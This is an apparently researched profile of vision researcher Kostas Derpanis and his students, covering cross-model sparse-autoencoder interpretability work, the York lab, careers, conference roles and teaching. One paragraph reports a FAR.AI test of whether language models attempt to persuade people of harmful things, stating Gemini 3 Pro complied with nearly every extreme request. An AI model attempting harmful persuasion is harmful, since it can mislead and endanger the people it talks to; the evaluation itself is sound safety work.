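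The "crosscoders" in concurrent work by Lindsey and colleagues have a similar problem. A crosscoder also uses one code to reconstruct several sets of activations, but it calculates the code from all of them together. The sets can come from different layers of one model, or from a model before and after further training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that the joint loss favours shared features over exclusive ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses a variant that reserves some entries for shared features, which leaves the others freer to represent model-specific features.

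Features that seem exclusive to one model may not be. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that features apparently found only in the chat version of a language model are specific to it. A USAE identifies exclusive concepts differently, by which models they fire in, so the same fault may not apply. But a perspective concept could fail to fire in SigLIP just because it was never in the top K there. Training a simple classifier to detect perspective from SigLIP's activations would test more directly whether the information is missing.

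Later methods try to align the networks' concepts more closely. In *SPARC* (2025), Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini add up the scores from all the networks and then keep the same K concepts for each. The labels of the pictures that most strongly activated a concept in different networks had an average overlap of 0.80, against 0.22 for a USAE. The USAE's score probably understates how well the method can work. They had adapted it to different data and added a network that processes text, and their version captured only 11% of the variation in its DINO activations, compared with 77% for DinoV2 in the original paper. SPARC's overlap is also partly built in, because the method uses the same concepts for every network. This makes it a poor tool for finding concepts specific to one network, such as DinoV2's perspective concepts.

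Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that a USAE aligns only the numbering of the concepts, while each network keeps its own dictionary. They instead use one dictionary for all the networks, with a smaller private contribution for each. On the same three types of network, they found that a USAE captured 61% of the variation when it reconstructed a network from that network's own code, but only 20% when it used another network's code. Their shared dictionary captured 54%, but this isn't directly comparable with the 20%, because it reconstructs each network from that network's own activations. The 20% is more useful because it suggests that the networks have something in common, but that most of what a final layer contains doesn't carry over through a USAE.

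Energy measures how much a concept helps to reconstruct activations, which may differ from how much it affects the network's output. A common background colour, for example, could have high energy without influencing the predicted label. Derpanis's 2024 papers did test for effects on behaviour. In the connectome study, accuracy fell faster when Kowal and colleagues suppressed concepts than when they suppressed random directions. In the video study, Kowal and colleagues ranked attention heads by importance and removed the lowest third, which raised accuracy on six types of spilling action from 37.1% to 41.4%. The USAE paper has no equivalent experiment.

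Zhu and Luo ran such a test on their own method, using a simple classifier they had trained on the activations. The classifier gave the same answer as with the full dictionary in 62–88% of cases when it had only the ten most influential shared concepts, and in 26–48% when those ten were removed. A similar test on a USAE would show whether its most universal concepts also matter for decisions.

Three networks are also a small sample for a claim about universality, especially as all three are vision transformers. The USAE worked on pictures outside ImageNet, with only moderate losses on most tests with textures and celebrity faces, but those tests don't show whether its dictionary transfers to new kinds of network. Zhu and Luo have since tested their method on ConvNeXt, a network of an older, convolutional type, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues have applied SPARC to ten encoders, including some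 for text.

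## Whom has he trained, and what does he say in public?

The four main interpretability papers each have Matthew Kowal or Harrish Thasarathan as first author. Both did graduate work under Derpanis at York as members of the Computational Vision and Imaging Lab (CVIL), which he founded and directs with Marcus Brubaker and Michael Brown.

### The York lab

The three directors work on fairly different things. Brown holds a Canada Research Chair in Computer Vision and studies how cameras turn incoming light into pictures, according to York University's *Michael S. Brown*. For a 2022 project on the lab's *Publications* list, he and two colleagues used an off-the-shelf 360-degree camera to measure brightness across a whole scene, a task normally done with an instrument that measures one spot at a time. Brubaker works on generative models and on recovering the 3D shapes of proteins and viruses from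 electron microscope images. Derpanis has more in common with Brubaker, his co-author on Wavelet Flow and the view synthesis papers.

Brubaker announced the lab's website in 2023, but the lab may be older. The publication list doesn't date it, because it goes back to 2020, when Derpanis was still at Ryerson. On *About Me*, Brubaker also announced a leave from York, starting on 1 August 2024, to work at Google DeepMind. He stopped accepting new students at that point, which left Derpanis and Brown to take them on.

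Derpanis can't admit a student alone. A central committee in the department decides in consultation with professors, so CVIL asks applicants on its *Join Us* page to name the lab's directors in their York applications. The lab starts interviewing in January for the following September, and it normally funds its master's and doctoral students in full.

### Matthew Kowal

Kowal studied under Derpanis for seven years at two universities. He arrived with a degree in applied mathematics and engineering from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, and some experience at an engineering firm, where he inspected bridges and designed heating and plumbing systems. In the acknowledgements of his 2025 dissertation, *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time*, he thanks Derpanis for taking a chance on someone "who didn't know how to code".

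Derpanis and Neil Bruce co-supervised Kowal's master's degree at Ryerson from 2018 to 2020. His thesis, *An Evaluation of Modalities for Action Recognition*, measured how useful different kinds of input are to a program that recognises actions in video. Kowal also worked with Bruce, Derpanis and Md Amirul Islam on what image networks retain about position. Many of these networks average each channel over the whole picture before giving an answer. The team found that the order of the channels still carried information about position, even though the averaging ought to erase it. They could also identify the channels tied to one region of the picture and make a network perform worse there.

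Kowal says he did his PhD at York from 2020 to 2025, with Derpanis as his supervisor. He therefore enrolled a year before Derpanis got a job there, though Derpanis already had an adjunct post, which probably made the arrangement possible. Kowal recalls that the two of them switched labs partway through.

The dissertation has three parts, covering the work on static and dynamic information, the discovery of concepts in video models, and the connectome. Kowal did the second as an intern at Toyota Research Institute in California, which probably explains why it is the only main interpretability paper on which Derpanis isn't the last author. Wildes, who supervised Derpanis's doctorate, worked on the other two, and Kowal calls him his "grand-supervisor".

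The external examiner, a specialist from outside the university who assesses a thesis, was David Bau of Northeastern University. He was a sensible choice because in 2017 he and his colleagues had tested single units in vision networks against a predefined list of concepts, and much of Kowal's thesis is about doing without such a list.

In 2025 Kowal joined FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. An early version of its page *Matthew Kowal* lists him as a research resident, and he later became a member of technical staff. Much of his work there dealt with persuasion by language models. He and his colleagues built a test of whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful, rather than whether it would succeed. When FAR.AI tested newer models in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude almost always refused on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied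 with nearly every request.

His other project at FAR.AI was closer to his doctoral research. Developers often want to know which training examples caused a model to behave in a certain way. Influence functions, the classical tool, estimate how much each training example affected the model's output on one test example, but they are slow and tend to pick out training examples that share the test example's wording instead of its meaning. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) replaced the test example with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. They also found that a much simpler method, which uses a basic detector for the concept, approximates the full calculation. In their tests, it did about as well as influence functions and ran more than 20 times faster, but it got worse when the data differed a lot from the detector's training data.

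Kowal now works at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting and changing what AI models have learned. FAR.AI's current page, also titled *Matthew Kowal*, describes his job there in the past tense, and he co-wrote Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* in May 2026 and another study that summer. The date of his move is unclear. The published version of the USAE paper from 2025 already lists Goodfire among his affiliations, but *Concept Influence*, from February 2026, lists only FAR.AI. Papers often credit the place where the work was done, so he may have left FAR.AI before *Concept Influence* came out.

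The later Goodfire study is relevant to the methods he worked on at York. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each concept a single direction, so a concept can vary only in strength. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes a method that gives each concept a block of several directions, which switch on together. In the vision model DINOv3, one block responded to arches, and its activations changed smoothly from the foot of an arch to the top. Most of the 32,000 concepts they found in that model used two to four dimensions. A USAE also allows only one direction per concept, so if other vision models are similar, it probably splits some concepts across several entries.

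### Thasarathan, and people who may not be students

Thasarathan (Harry) studied computer science at Ontario Tech University, east of Toronto, and graduated in 2021. Undergraduate projects included models of how people walk and software that colours line drawings for animated films while keeping the colours steady from frame to frame. Thasarathan then began a master's degree at York under Derpanis, listed under the year 2023. The USAE paper still lists Thasarathan at York and the Vector Institute in 2025. A doctorate under Derpanis is the likely explanation, but neither of them has confirmed it on their own web pages.

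Jason Yu, Adam Harley and Mattie Tesfaldet have also written papers with Derpanis, but that isn't enough to call them his students. Yu's papers on Wavelet Flow and view synthesis, for instance, have both Derpanis and Brubaker as co-authors, and the author lists don't show whether one or both supervised Yu. Julian Forsyth was second author on the USAE paper and was at York when it appeared, but that isn't enough to call Forsyth his student either.

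### Editor and conference organiser

Derpanis has been an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* (TPAMI), a leading computer vision journal, since at least 2022. An associate editor finds reviewers for a submitted paper, weighs their reports and recommends whether the journal should publish it.

Much of his conference work has been publicity. On the 2022 version of his homepage, he listed himself as social media chair of three major conferences, CVPR 2022, the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) 2022 and the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) 2023. He was later publicity chair of CVPR 2025. These roles involve announcing deadlines and promoting the programme, and give him no say over which papers are accepted. He was also an area chair at ECCV 2022, a role that involves overseeing the reviews for a batch of papers and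 recommending which to accept.

Derpanis will be a program chair for CVPR 2028, which is a large responsibility. Computer vision researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and a paper at CVPR can help a student get a job. The conference now receives more than ten thousand submissions a year. The program chairs together recruit the area chairs, set the reviewing rules and deadlines, and make the final decisions on which papers to accept and which ones get a talk. They can read only a tiny fraction of the submissions, so most of their influence comes through the rules they set and the area chairs they choose.

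On 1 November 2025, Derpanis passed on a notice that the CVPR 2026 abstract deadline would have no extensions or exceptions. Within a week, the submission website broke down and the organisers extended the deadline by 24 hours.

### Slides and posts

Derpanis makes the lecture slides for his graduate course available for free on the page *EECS 6322 Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, as documents and video files. The 38 topics start with an introduction and a lecture on ethics, privacy and security in machine learning, then cover the basics of neural networks, object recognition, video, image generation and 3D scenes. One lecture is about understanding what convolutional networks have learned, and the last is about adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a network. He credits seven other researchers, including Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li, with much of the material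 in the slides.

He keeps the course fairly current. In July 2025 he announced new lectures on Gaussian splatting and on flow matching, the technique behind the point tracker he worked on that year. The videos had no narration yet, though he planned to add it, so anyone learning alone would also need a textbook, and the page links to several free ones.

His posts on Bluesky, which survive in a third-party copy of his feed, are mostly short, and many just share conference news or other people's papers. A few give an opinion about research or training. On 1 November 2025, he told people looking for a PhD program that "it all starts with great supervision" and advised them to choose wisely, linking to an article in *Nature*. Kowal had written much the same in his dissertation three months earlier, calling a great supervisor "by far the most important part" of staying motivated. He also said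 that Derpanis had taught him to care about details and to anticipate which research directions would succeed. This is only one student's account, and acknowledgements are usually kind.

Six days later, Derpanis joked about a job applicant who, when asked to explain backpropagation, answers "PyTorch". Backpropagation calculates how to adjust each connection strength in a network, and PyTorch is a popular software package that does this automatically. The joke is about people who can run the software without knowing what it does. His course fits this view, with lectures on backpropagation and optimisation before the one on PyTorch.

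His #KostasThoughts archive has a wider range and, by his own description, covers research, teaching, academia, AI, productivity and life.

### Risk and regulation

There is no known statement by Derpanis alone on AI risk, AI safety or AI regulation, and the absence of one doesn't indicate what he thinks. The ethics lecture shows that he considers the subject worth teaching, but its title doesn't reveal a position. Kowal's dissertation has sections on regulation and existential risk from AI, but the views in them are Kowal's.

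The closest thing to a statement from Derpanis is a short passage in the introduction to the USAE paper, which he wrote with Thasarathan, Forsyth, Fel and Kowal. They argue that people need to understand what networks represent internally to reduce the risks of using them and to comply with regulation. Most interpretability research studies one model at a time. They write that this makes risk management "unmanageable" as more and more capable models appear, and that a common basis for describing what is inside the models may make it more practical.

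An inspector who has worked out what one of a USAE's concepts means would save effort by reusing that work on the next model. This is plausible for concepts that the models really share. It helps less with a concept that only one model has, and a dangerous surprise could easily be one of those. A USAE can flag some concepts as exclusive to one network, but the inspector would still have to study those one model at a time.

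The five authors give this as a reason for doing the research, but they don't test it. Their experiments involve no deployed product or legal requirement. On regulation, they cite a 2021 European Commission document and a 2023 White House document, apparently the proposal for the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, shortly before the paper first came out. Introductions to interpretability papers often include passages like this, so this one is weak evidence of how much any one of the five cares about regulation.
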